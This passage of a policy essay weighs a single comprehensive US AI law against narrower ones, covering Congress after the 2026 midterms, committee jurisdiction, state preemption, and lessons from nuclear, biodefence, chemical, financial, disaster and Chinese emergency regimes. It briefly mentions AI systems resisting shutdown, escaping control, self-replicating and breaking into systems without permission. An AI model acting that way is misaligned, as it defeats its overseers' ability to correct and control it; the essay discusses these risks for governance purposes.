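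Europe's duties on general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025. So within a single comprehensive act, the part that resembles a frontier law started first and the broad part was delayed. A supporter of comprehensive law can fairly reply that the delayed high-risk duties are still law and have a start date, which is more than most American proposals have achieved.

Executive action is quicker than legislation, but it can also be undone more quickly. President Biden issued an order on AI oversight in 2023, and President Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

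### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats in January, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans to pass them. To override a presidential veto with every member voting, they would need 290 votes in the House, including up to 31 Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, including 11 Republicans.

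President Trump might veto any strong bill. He has said that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that because any bill has to survive the president's veto, Congress has an opportunity to pass light-touch rules that deal with the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. This is a reasonable account of which bills could become law, but it doesn't show that those bills would be strong enough to prevent a catastrophe.

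Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March recommendations, on topics such as child safety, electricity prices and intellectual property. A bill on those topics might well get signed, but it would do almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

Public concern is high but hard to interpret. In an NBC exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, MeriTalk reports. Because the question combined the two subjects, the results don't separate voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of losing control of AI. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, among other things, according to Crowell & Moring. No bill on catastrophic risk has come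 close to that. A September poll cited by AP, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, is a better sign of concern about the technology itself.

Members of Congress have introduced or planned many AI bills. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for legislation on AI systems and data centres. Sanders and Casar have introduced their ban on superintelligence in both chambers, Crowell & Moring reports, and Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. But Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan may advance a stronger version without Obernolte, who hasn't signed on to her changes. That version may gain Democratic votes but lose the Republican sponsor who made the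 bill look passable.

Senators have found agreement just as difficult. In September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, separate talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz still hopes that the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the new Congress, according to WFTV. If he means it, a law confined to catastrophic risk may have better prospects than one that also covers jobs, privacy and discrimination.

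Congress can also enact a small measure by attaching it to a bill it has to pass anyway. Lau and colleagues report that in November lawmakers were trying to use the annual defence bill to limit chip exports, with support from the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House. A short bill on DNA screening could in principle be passed the same way, but a comprehensive AI code would be much too large and contentious to add to a defence bill.

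### Whose bill is it?

Congress divides its work among committees, and AI falls to many of them. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked for a new panel on AI, citing its reach across national security, cybersecurity, biotechnology, energy, communications, financial markets and workforce development, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Luján wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane."

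This division most reduces the chances of a comprehensive bill. Suppose each committee has a 70% chance of approving its part of a bill. If the committees decide independently, a bill that needs one committee's approval has a 70% chance of getting it, while a bill that needs four approvals has only a 24% chance of getting them all (0.7⁴). The true difference is probably smaller, because party leaders can press several committees to move together. Still, the need for several approvals helps explain why a bill that covers everything might have the lower odds in the earlier example.

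Luján's proposed select committee would hold hearings, recommend policy and coordinate the other committees without replacing them. Senator Ruben Gallego had made a similar request two weeks earlier. In November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both candidates for majority leader to back the idea and withheld his endorsement in the meantime.

The senators who would lose influence were unenthusiastic. Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the Finance Committee, said he would want to see the specifics, and Sanders, who is expected to chair the committee on health and labour, didn't immediately endorse the proposal, according to WFTV. Cruz, the current head of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". Chris Van Hollen, one of the two candidates for Democratic leader, supported a joint committee, but on 1 December Democrats re-elected Chuck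 Schumer, who hasn't said where he stands.

The House has the same problem. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel in order to protect their own jurisdictions. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to chair the Science Committee, has made AI one of her three legislative priorities there, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Republican Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in June that he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

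Some of this is surely about status, but the committees also have staff who know their fields. Supporters of separate instruments make the same argument for existing regulators. A select committee could collect evidence on all the pathways and leave the drafting to the other committees, but it could not force a reluctant chair to act.

### The dispute over state law

The hardest political question is preemption, or whether federal law should override state law. Technology companies want one national standard. The safety groups, unions and state legislators who might otherwise support a federal bill mostly don't want to give up the laws states have already passed.

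So far the companies have had little success in blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on these laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then tried to block them without Congress. His executive order that December set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that laws like Colorado's are preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

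Preemption also hurt the June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act. For three years, the draft would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models, but not those on their use and deployment. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that the draft turned the existing floor into a ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

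The main trade union federation and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the preemption clause, Roll Call reported, and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft on the day it appeared. These critics objected to the powers it would take from the states, and few seem to have minded that one bill covered several pathways. A sponsor could therefore probably improve a bill's chances more by changing the preemption clause than by removing a pathway.

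Trahan's November revision does change it, by making the federal rules a minimum that state laws can exceed. This should help win Democrats' support, but it keeps much of the variation between states that industry wanted to remove. It can also be unclear which law is more protective, for example if a state requires reports within 72 hours and the federal law allows 15 days but covers more kinds of incident. The courts will have to settle such cases unless Congress says who should.

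Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says inconsistent state rules are especially hard on small businesses. CCIA estimates that preemption would gain the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The complaint about small businesses also carries little weight against frontier laws, which apply to a handful of very large companies.

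Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, has suggested leaving children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and having the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This division suits the layered design well, but the state laws on frontier developers deal with those same catastrophic risks, so Congress would remove them under a strict version of it. A federal floor that leaves state laws in place is safer, because a state attorney general could still enforce the state's own law if a future administration stopped enforcing the federal one.

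### Does a partial law help or hinder the next one?

Supporters of small steps argue that a partial law creates officials who know the subject, companies that are used to complying, and evidence about what is missing. Critics reply that public attention doesn't last, and that legislators who have passed something will say they have dealt with the problem.

California's law supports the first argument. Other states copied it, and the FRONTIER Act builds on it. Wiener has since won a seat in Congress, where he wants independently verified safety standards, according to Crowell & Moring. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports mandatory audits, told AP that she is more optimistic about federal regulation than a year ago, partly because state laws have increased the pressure.

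A partial law can also hold back a stronger one, as happened in New York. The state's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, California had enacted SB 53, and she and the legislature had agreed on amendments that brought New York's law close to California's. SB 53 gave New York a text to copy, but it also gave opponents of anything stricter a respectable alternative to support. Nor did passing a modest law end the industry's opposition. A political fund backed by AI investors spent more than $8 million against the New York law's author, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*.

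American privacy law is the standard example of narrow laws that never grew into a general one. But holding out for a better law can also waste a chance to legislate. In 2023 Schumer organised nine closed-door forums on AI for senators, which led to a report the following year. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, point out that bills on deceptive election material, political advertising, high-risk AI and personal data all failed in that period despite bipartisan support. They partly blame the secrecy, while Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Several of those bills were quite narrow, so a narrow bill isn't guaranteed to pass.

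The fear that a partial law will use up the opening makes most sense when a full law is within reach. Even if passing a partial law ends all hope of a full one, it is still worth doing if the partial law's share of the full law's benefit is larger than the chance that the full law would otherwise have passed. For example, a partial law that provides a fifth of the benefit is well worth passing when a full law has a 10% chance, but not when a disaster has raised that chance to 50%.

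With the present veto, the chance of a comprehensive federal law looks much nearer 10% than 50%, which favours taking a partial law if one is available. Its sponsors could make a further law more likely by requiring the responsible agency to report to Congress every year on the dangers the first law leaves out, and by putting an expiry date on any preemption of state law but not on the safety duties. The expiry date would give the companies a reason to negotiate again.

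## What national regimes for other catastrophes show

Governments have joined, split and abandoned programmes against other catastrophes many times. The United States offers five useful cases.

| Risk | What the government changed | Problem it hoped to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Split one commission into a regulator and a research agency (1974) | The same body promoted reactors and policed them |
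| Biological weapons and outbreaks | Kept many departments, two of which jointly control dangerous pathogens (2002) | Weak control of laboratories before the anthrax letters |
| Chemical plants | Created a separate security programme (2007) and let it lapse (2023) | Terrorists might attack a plant or steal from it |
| Finance | Kept the sector regulators and put a council above them (2010) | Nobody watched the whole financial system |
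| Disasters | Merged 22 agencies into one department (2003) | Agencies had failed to share information before the September 11 attacks |

Five cases are very few, and people remember these because something went wrong. Budgets, leaders and laws changed along with the organisation charts. Governments also tend to reorganise an agency just after it has failed. Suppose an agency has a serious failure in one year out of five, purely by chance, and politicians reorganise it each time. In 80% of cases the next year will pass without a serious failure, even if the reorganisation achieved nothing. The cases are therefore better evidence of how a design can fail than of how often it succeeds.

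### Nuclear power: separating the promoter from the regulator

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 and in 1954 gave it the conflicting jobs of encouraging a civilian nuclear industry and making sure that the industry's reactors were safe. By the early 1970s many critics thought it regulated too weakly. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the safety work, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs.

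On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the commission. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), the official historians' account of the break-up, records that the NRC and a new Energy Research and Development Administration both opened on 19 January 1975. The research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The law separated promotion from safety, but it also gathered energy research in one place. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) presents the bill as a way to consolidate federal functions and manage them more efficiently.

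The split didn't immediately produce a new kind of regulator. Four of the first five commissioners had worked at or with the old commission, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's work, even though the split had ended the regulator's legal duty to promote nuclear power four years earlier.

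The NRC has lasted, however. Wellock and Boyle describe how it survived an attempt to dismantle it in the early 1980s, and it still licenses reactors half a century after it opened. Its independence is less secure. Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* argues that the agency has never been fully independent of the rest of the government. In 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners and ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

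Proposed AI laws would create a conflict much like the old commission's. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model, but the Commerce Department also promotes American AI exports. That gives the secretary a reason to hesitate before declaring that an American model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's draft has the same weakness, since only Commerce could ask a judge to act. Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the power to an independent commission, or by letting a second body use it too.

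A nuclear regulator with no duty to promote the industry is biased towards caution, because the public will blame it for an accident but not for a useful reactor that nobody built. That bias is easier to accept when a law covers only catastrophic risks than when it covers every use of AI.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is narrower than the body that advocates of a comprehensive programme want, though they sometimes cite nuclear regulation as a model. It licenses reactors and civilian nuclear materials, while other departments handle nuclear weapons and the security of the power grid, so it looks more like the frontier regulator in a layered design. It also has an easier job than an AI regulator would. A thief can copy an AI model in hours, but a reactor takes years to build and can't move, so the NRC can inspect it long before it becomes dangerous.

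### Biology: many departments and no settled leader

The United States controls its most dangerous pathogens through the Select Agent Program. Congress first ordered controls on shipments in 1996, after a man with extremist connections had obtained plague bacteria by post. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the controls to laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens but don't ship them. The health department covers pathogens that threaten people, the agriculture department covers those that threaten animals and crops, and they share responsibility for those that threaten both. The FBI checks the people who will have access.

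Dividing the work by expertise seems sensible, and a laboratory that holds only shared agents can register with either department. But both departments also run laboratories of their own, which recreated the Atomic Energy Commission's problem on a smaller scale. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2017 that the programme wasn't structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw.

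Government laboratories were also responsible for two of the worst lapses. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the health agency that helps run the programme, may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax. The next year the Defense Department discovered that an army laboratory in Utah had been sending nearly 200 laboratories live anthrax that was supposed to be dead. An AI regulator would face a similar problem if it had to judge models its own government was using.

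Biodefence includes intelligence, vaccines, disease surveillance and hospital planning as well as laboratory controls. In 2011 the GAO counted more than two dozen presidential appointees with some responsibility for biodefence and found that nobody was in charge of all of it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private group led by former senior officials, reached a similar conclusion in 2015. It recommended that the vice president take charge and that the government plan biodefence spending as one budget.

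The government instead published a national strategy in 2018 that put the health secretary in the lead and had a committee of departments coordinate the work. In February 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading, the GAO warned that the departments still lacked clear processes and roles for making decisions together. Leadership of the federal response then changed twice in about seven weeks. The health secretary led at first, the vice president took over in late February, and by the middle of March the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was coordinating much of the operation.

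That is good evidence that a coordinating committee on paper may not settle who decides in an emergency. It's weaker evidence for the commission's remedy, since a clear leader can also make a poor decision more quickly. The vice president did take charge, and the American response still went badly by most accounts, partly because of faulty early tests and disagreement about what to do.

The comparison with AI is unusually direct because these same departments are responsible for the biological risks from AI. There are already many biodefence bodies, and the screening of DNA orders has added another. A new AI agency would join them and replace few of them, so its creators would need to decide in advance which official it should warn about a dangerous model and what that official must then do.

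### Chemical plants: a specialist programme that lapsed

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007. Under the programme, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), a plant that held more than a set amount of a dangerous chemical had to report it. If officials judged the plant to be high-risk, its owners wrote a security plan that met 18 standards, such as those on fences, staff vetting and incident reports. The department set the goals and let the plant choose how to meet them.

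The programme began badly. A congressman complained in The Washington Times (2012) that by the end of 2011 its staff hadn't approved any of more than 4,000 plans. The department was only four years old when it took on chemical plants, so it had none of the advantages of an established regulator.

According to the GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021), at least 550 of the programme's 3,300 plants also came under other federal chemical programmes. A year later the agencies compared their lists properly and found more than 2,000 such plants. So for about 15 years nobody had known that most of the plants came under more than one programme.

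The law also left gaps. It exempted more than 1,600 water and wastewater plants, which often store dangerous chemicals close to cities, and the other programmes that covered these plants had no equivalent for four of the 18 standards. In October 2022 experts from Homeland Security and the Environmental Protection Agency agreed that these gaps existed. The two agencies then offered the plants voluntary help and didn't ask Congress to change the law.

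The GAO wanted the programmes to share information, but an opponent of one programme used its findings to argue against it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the chemical programme for two years. Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme's authority expired on 28 July. Paul argued that the rules burdened business and that the GAO had found that much of the programme duplicated others. He offered to let the bill through if the Senate added his measure against duplicate programmes, according to Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023). Axios expected Congress to renew the programme that September, but three years later Congress still hadn't renewed it.

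Plants no longer have to keep a security plan or report their chemicals. They also can't have names checked against the terrorist watchlist, which only the government can do. CISA, the cybersecurity agency that ran the programme, had been checking about 300 new names a day, and within three months of the lapse more than 25,000 people had gone unchecked. The agency was arguing for its own programme, and nobody knows whether any of those people was dangerous. The lapse also affected other protections. The Congressional Research Service points out that vetting supported other standards, such as cybersecurity, and that the compulsory incident reports had informed the agency's voluntary advice.

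GAO's *Chemical Security*, a follow-up published in September 2026, found that the number of CISA staff working on the chemical sector had fallen from 214 to 52 between the 2024 and 2025 financial years. Much of the fall came well over a year after the lapse, when the administration was cutting staff across the agency, so the lapse may explain only part of it. This evidence concerns missing protection rather than an attack. Attacks on chemical plants are so rare that a few years without one would not show much about whether the programme worked.

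CISA would also run the AI Kill Switch Act. Chemical security shows that the agency can lose a specialist programme even when almost the whole House and much of the regulated industry want to keep it. A second law that CISA relies on, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. It lapsed during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, and in September Congress extended it only into early December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Paul has again held up a longer renewal, this time over free speech. Industry groups warn that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse that helps companies and agencies find and fix vulnerabilities as AI improves.

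Expiry dates matter to the choice between one law and several. Suppose a law expires every two years and has a 90% chance of renewal each time. The chance that it is still in force after ten years and five renewals is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A single law covering three pathways therefore has a 59% chance of preserving everything and a 41% chance of leaving nothing. If three separate laws on the same terms, one for each pathway, succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three survive is only about 21%, but the chance that at least one does is 93%.

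A permanent law, like the NRC's, avoids the risk of not being renewed. An expiry date, like the one Mehta proposes for a coordinator of AI safety reports, is better suited to powers that are open to abuse than to basic safety duties.

### Finance: a council above the regulators

American International Group (AIG), an insurer that nearly collapsed in September 2008, had many regulators. State officials supervised its insurance businesses, and a small federal agency for savings banks supervised the parent company. One of AIG's units had promised to cover enormous losses on mortgage investments, but nobody was responsible for assessing what would happen to other firms if AIG couldn't pay. The government's commitments to rescue it eventually reached about $182 billion.

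In response, Congress kept most of the financial regulators separate and in 2010 placed a new Financial Stability Oversight Council above them. It abolished only the savings-bank agency and created a consumer bureau. The treasury secretary chairs the council, and its ten voting members include the heads of the main federal regulators. They share information and look for dangers that cross the boundaries between their agencies. The council can recommend that a regulator tighten its rules. By a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, it can also place a large non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's failure might threaten the whole financial system.

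The council first used this second power in July 2013, three years after Congress created it. It designated four companies in all: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. By the end of 2018, none was still designated. GE Capital sold so much of its business that the council released it, which arguably means the designation worked. MetLife went to court and won in 2016, partly because the council hadn't considered what designation would cost the company. The council released AIG and Prudential after a new administration took office.

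The council's power to recommend has had at least one success. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission lacked a majority for stricter rules on money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008. The council published possible reforms and asked for comments, and the commission adopted rules of its own in 2014. Public pressure from the council probably helped, although the commission's membership had also changed.

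A council can't make up for a regulator that sees a problem and does too little about it. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though it had a supervisor with clear authority and a council had been watching the financial system for more than a decade. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but hadn't acted forcefully enough.

For AI, a council of this kind would partly address Kasirzadeh's worry about harms that each regulator considers too small to act on. Members could combine what they were seeing in health, energy and finance without giving up their powers. But they would need information to share. Financial regulators brought decades of data on the firms they supervised, while no federal regulator has yet had a general duty to supervise frontier developers. A council of only today's sector regulators would lack its most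 important member, so the model works best with a layered design, in which a frontier regulator sits beside the others.

The council took three years to designate anyone, and an AI company can release several generations of models in that time. Case-by-case selection may therefore be too slow for AI. Frontier laws usually pick developers by computing power and revenue, which are crude measures but let a company know at once whether the law applies.

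### Disasters: 22 agencies in one department

Emergency planners have long favoured an all-hazards approach, preparing first for what most disasters have in common. Floods, explosions and epidemics can all require evacuation, shelter, medical care and working radios, so a town can train one team for all of them and add special plans for radiation or disease. President Carter created FEMA in 1979 by merging several federal bodies that had each handled part of this work.

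In 2005 the GAO examined 36 capabilities that Homeland Security wanted emergency services to have and found that 30 were useful for both terrorist attacks and other disasters. The differences were mainly in prevention. An ambulance crew treats similar injuries after a bombing and a gas explosion, but the police work that might prevent a bombing does not prevent gas leaks.

The Department of Homeland Security, which opened in 2003, was a much larger attempt to bring agencies together. It combined 22 of them, with about 170,000 staff, including FEMA, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the customs and immigration services. FEMA's director no longer reported directly to the president, and the department moved some of FEMA's preparedness work elsewhere. Much of the new money and attention went to counterterrorism.

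In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans and killed well over a thousand people. Federal help came late, and thousands waited for days without enough food or water. FEMA's record before and after its merger into the Department of Homeland Security doesn't track its place in government, though its earlier supporters blamed the merger for the slow response.

| Disaster | FEMA's position | Usual verdict on the federal response |
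|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | Independent agency | Slow and disorganised |
| Midwest floods, 1993 | Independent agency with a new, experienced director | Much better |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Inside Homeland Security, without some of its preparedness work | A severe failure |
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | Inside Homeland Security, with its role restored | Mostly good |

FEMA had successes and failures both as an independent agency and inside the Department of Homeland Security. Leadership seems to explain at least as much of the difference as structure does. The director in 1993 had run a state's emergency services, while the director in 2005 had little experience of disasters before he joined FEMA. The storms also differed greatly in size, and Katrina broke the levees of New Orleans, which lies partly below sea level.

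The Coast Guard gives another reason not to blame the merger alone. It joined the same department on the same day as FEMA, yet it rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina. Congress had required the department to keep the Coast Guard intact, so its crews still had their own commanders, equipment and training. FEMA had no such protection until 2006, when Congress left it in the department but restored some of its autonomy. Congress returned FEMA's preparedness work, gave its head direct access to the president in emergencies, and barred the department from taking its functions away again.

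This is probably the most useful lesson for anyone designing a single AI agency. If Congress moved the Commerce Department's model testers into a large new body, the law could protect their budget and their direct access to whoever makes emergency decisions. Otherwise they might spend the first two years of the merger adjusting to new computer systems and managers while the models they test changed several times.

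The merger also failed to simplify congressional oversight. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks noted that the new department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. A single AI agency could easily face the same problem, since so many committees already claim jurisdiction over parts of AI policy.

### One assessment for six hazards

Some researchers want to extend the all-hazards idea from floods and bombs to threats against civilisation. Rumtin Sepasspour, a former adviser in the Australian prime minister's department, argues for this in *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), a report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. He thinks governments waste effort when they treat each catastrophe separately, because many need similar responses.

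Sepasspour distinguishes two kinds of policy. Overarching policy deals with catastrophic risks as a group, for example through a national risk assessment, a warning system or a plan for recovery. Cross-cutting policy works within one field, such as health, infrastructure or foreign affairs, and takes account of every catastrophe that affects it or that it could help prevent. A health ministry that builds spare hospital capacity, for instance, would be better prepared for a natural pandemic, an engineered one and the aftermath of a war.

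For AI, this argument is strongest for the response once harm has begun. Backup power helps a hospital through a storm or a cyberattack, whether a person or an AI launched the attack. The argument is much weaker for prevention, as the 2005 audit of emergency capabilities suggests. Adding hospital beds doesn't make a model safer, nor does testing whether a model resists shutdown protect anyone from volcanoes. Even in the response, the approach suits loss of control less well, because most emergency plans assume that the hazard isn't trying to defeat them. Sepasspour asks experts to do more research on all-hazards policy, so part of the case for it has yet to be made. He also co-founded Global Shield, an organisation that campaigns for the approach.

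A government can assess risks jointly without controlling them jointly. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, propose a single study that would ask what the risks are, how large they are, which actions would reduce them, and by how much. Their measure of an action's value for money is:

(probability of catastrophe without the action − probability with it) × severity ÷ cost

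If every global catastrophe is about equally severe, an official comparing two actions can ignore severity. Suppose one programme costs $100 million and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, while another costs $20 million and cuts it from 1% to 0.95%. The cheaper programme reduces the risk two and a half times as much per dollar. Baum and Barrett admit that severities differ, and for AI this matters a great deal. A law with California's threshold counts an event with 51 deaths as a catastrophe, so an official couldn't ignore severity when comparing action against such an event with action against a pandemic. The probabilities are also far harder to estimate for a loss of control of AI than for an asteroid impact.

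In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 ordered the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess threats that could destroy critical infrastructure or seriously harm human civilisation. Congress named six threats, which the American Enterprise Institute lists as AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The department commissioned the assessment from RAND, which published it in 2024.

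RAND (2024) found that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably rise further over the next decade, though not for every hazard. Human activity doesn't make volcanoes more active, for example. It also found causes common to all six hazards, including rapid technological change, immature and poorly coordinated governance, and failures of social development that make societies less stable. The hazards could also make one another worse. Despite these links, RAND recommended fitting the management to the hazard, because the hazards differ in how far their effects spread and how well scientists understand them. It didn't conclude that one body should manage all six.

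That combination is joint assessment with separate control. Astronomers go on tracking asteroids and health officials go on preparing for pandemics, while someone compares the dangers and looks for connections. This gives critics of fragmented policy some of what they want at little cost. But nobody has to act on the assessment, and the Act requires a new one only every ten years, which may suit supervolcanoes but is far too slow for AI. RAND finished its assessment before frontier models had broken into anyone's systems without permission. A joint assessment that included AI would need updating at least every year, though perhaps only in the AI chapter.

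### China's emergency system

China has gone further and brought AI into a national system for emergencies of every kind. It has been building that system since the early 2000s, and its Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In December 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards drafted guidelines that apply the same four phases to generative AI, and it issued the final version in September 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time.

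This spared officials from inventing an emergency procedure for AI, because they already had levels of severity, a division of responsibilities and a way to mobilise resources. An American governor or cabinet secretary who faced an escaped AI system would have to work out much more during the emergency.

The borrowed system covers much less of what makes AI different. China requires companies to register public-facing generative models that could influence public opinion and to pass a security assessment before release. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks for such services, mostly concerning issues such as forbidden content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. Zhang and colleagues find that the rules mainly target harms from content and ordinary security failures rather than catastrophe, and that preparedness during research and development remains underdeveloped.

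Zhang and colleagues recommend filling the gap with frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if its model crosses a dangerous threshold. They would also make evaluations for catastrophic risk compulsory. These policies would belong to the first two phases, prevention and monitoring, and Zhang and colleagues compare them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

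China already has some voluntary measures that a law could draw on. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk, with thresholds for cyberattack, biological threats and loss of control. A model that neared a yellow line would need stronger protection and more oversight, and crossing a red line could stop its release or further development. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies promised to test their models before release and throughout their use. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but has not published the results.

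China's experience so far supports combining the response to AI disasters with the response to other disasters. It gives much less support to the idea that a general emergency system will produce the specialised tests and thresholds needed for prevention, since Chinese developers and researchers are having to write those separately. Published plans don't show how well the system would work, and no AI emergency on the scale of an earthquake has tested it. Officials who know how to evacuate a city may still not know whether to switch off a model that its hospitals depend on.

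## What international regimes for other catastrophes show

A national legislature can make its agencies work together, but there is no world legislature that can make governments do the same. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it, and most treaties let them leave. So the choice between one international programme and many depends partly on which states would join each.

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) maps the international rules on eight hazards that might kill a tenth of humanity or more: AI, asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, supervolcanoes, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), unknown risks, and pandemics grouped with biological and chemical weapons. It also covers inequality and ecological collapse, two drivers that make societies more fragile.

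International rules mostly cover nuclear weapons, climate, disease, and chemical and biological weapons, though enforcement is often weak. Other catastrophic hazards have far fewer rules, and no international body has the power to coordinate the response to all these hazards. International attention also doesn't match the size of the danger. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that supervolcanic eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years and catastrophic asteroid impacts once every several hundred thousand. Yet asteroids have a UN committee and a warning network, while no global organisation is responsible for volcanic risk. This is surely partly because people might be able to deflect an asteroid but can't stop an eruption.

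AI is among the gaps that Rhodes and Kemp found in their 2019 survey. They looked at AI-enabled cyberwarfare, where they found a non-binding legal manual; autonomous weapons, where talks had been fruitless; and machines with roughly human abilities that escape control or serve a bad purpose, where they found no international law. Since then the Council of Europe has opened an AI treaty for signature, but it concerns human rights and democracy, and its members don't have to apply it to national security.

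Rhodes and Kemp want researchers to look for instruments that work against several risks. They don't propose a single world body, but they suggest a UN coordinator if action on one risk turns out to make another worse.

### Six arguments about centralising

Kemp also co-wrote the most direct study of the question for AI. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines what happens when governments put a set of issues under one global institution.

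One argument for a central body is that it would have more political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has such authority that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Cihon and colleagues count this authority as a strength, but it can also discourage good policy in related fields. An AI organisation that existed mainly to spread the technology's benefits might discourage biosecurity rules in the same way.

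A single organisation would also be more efficient and easier for countries to take part in. There are hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own meetings and reports, which lawyers call "treaty congestion". A small country with three qualified diplomats could follow the work of one AI organisation but not ten.

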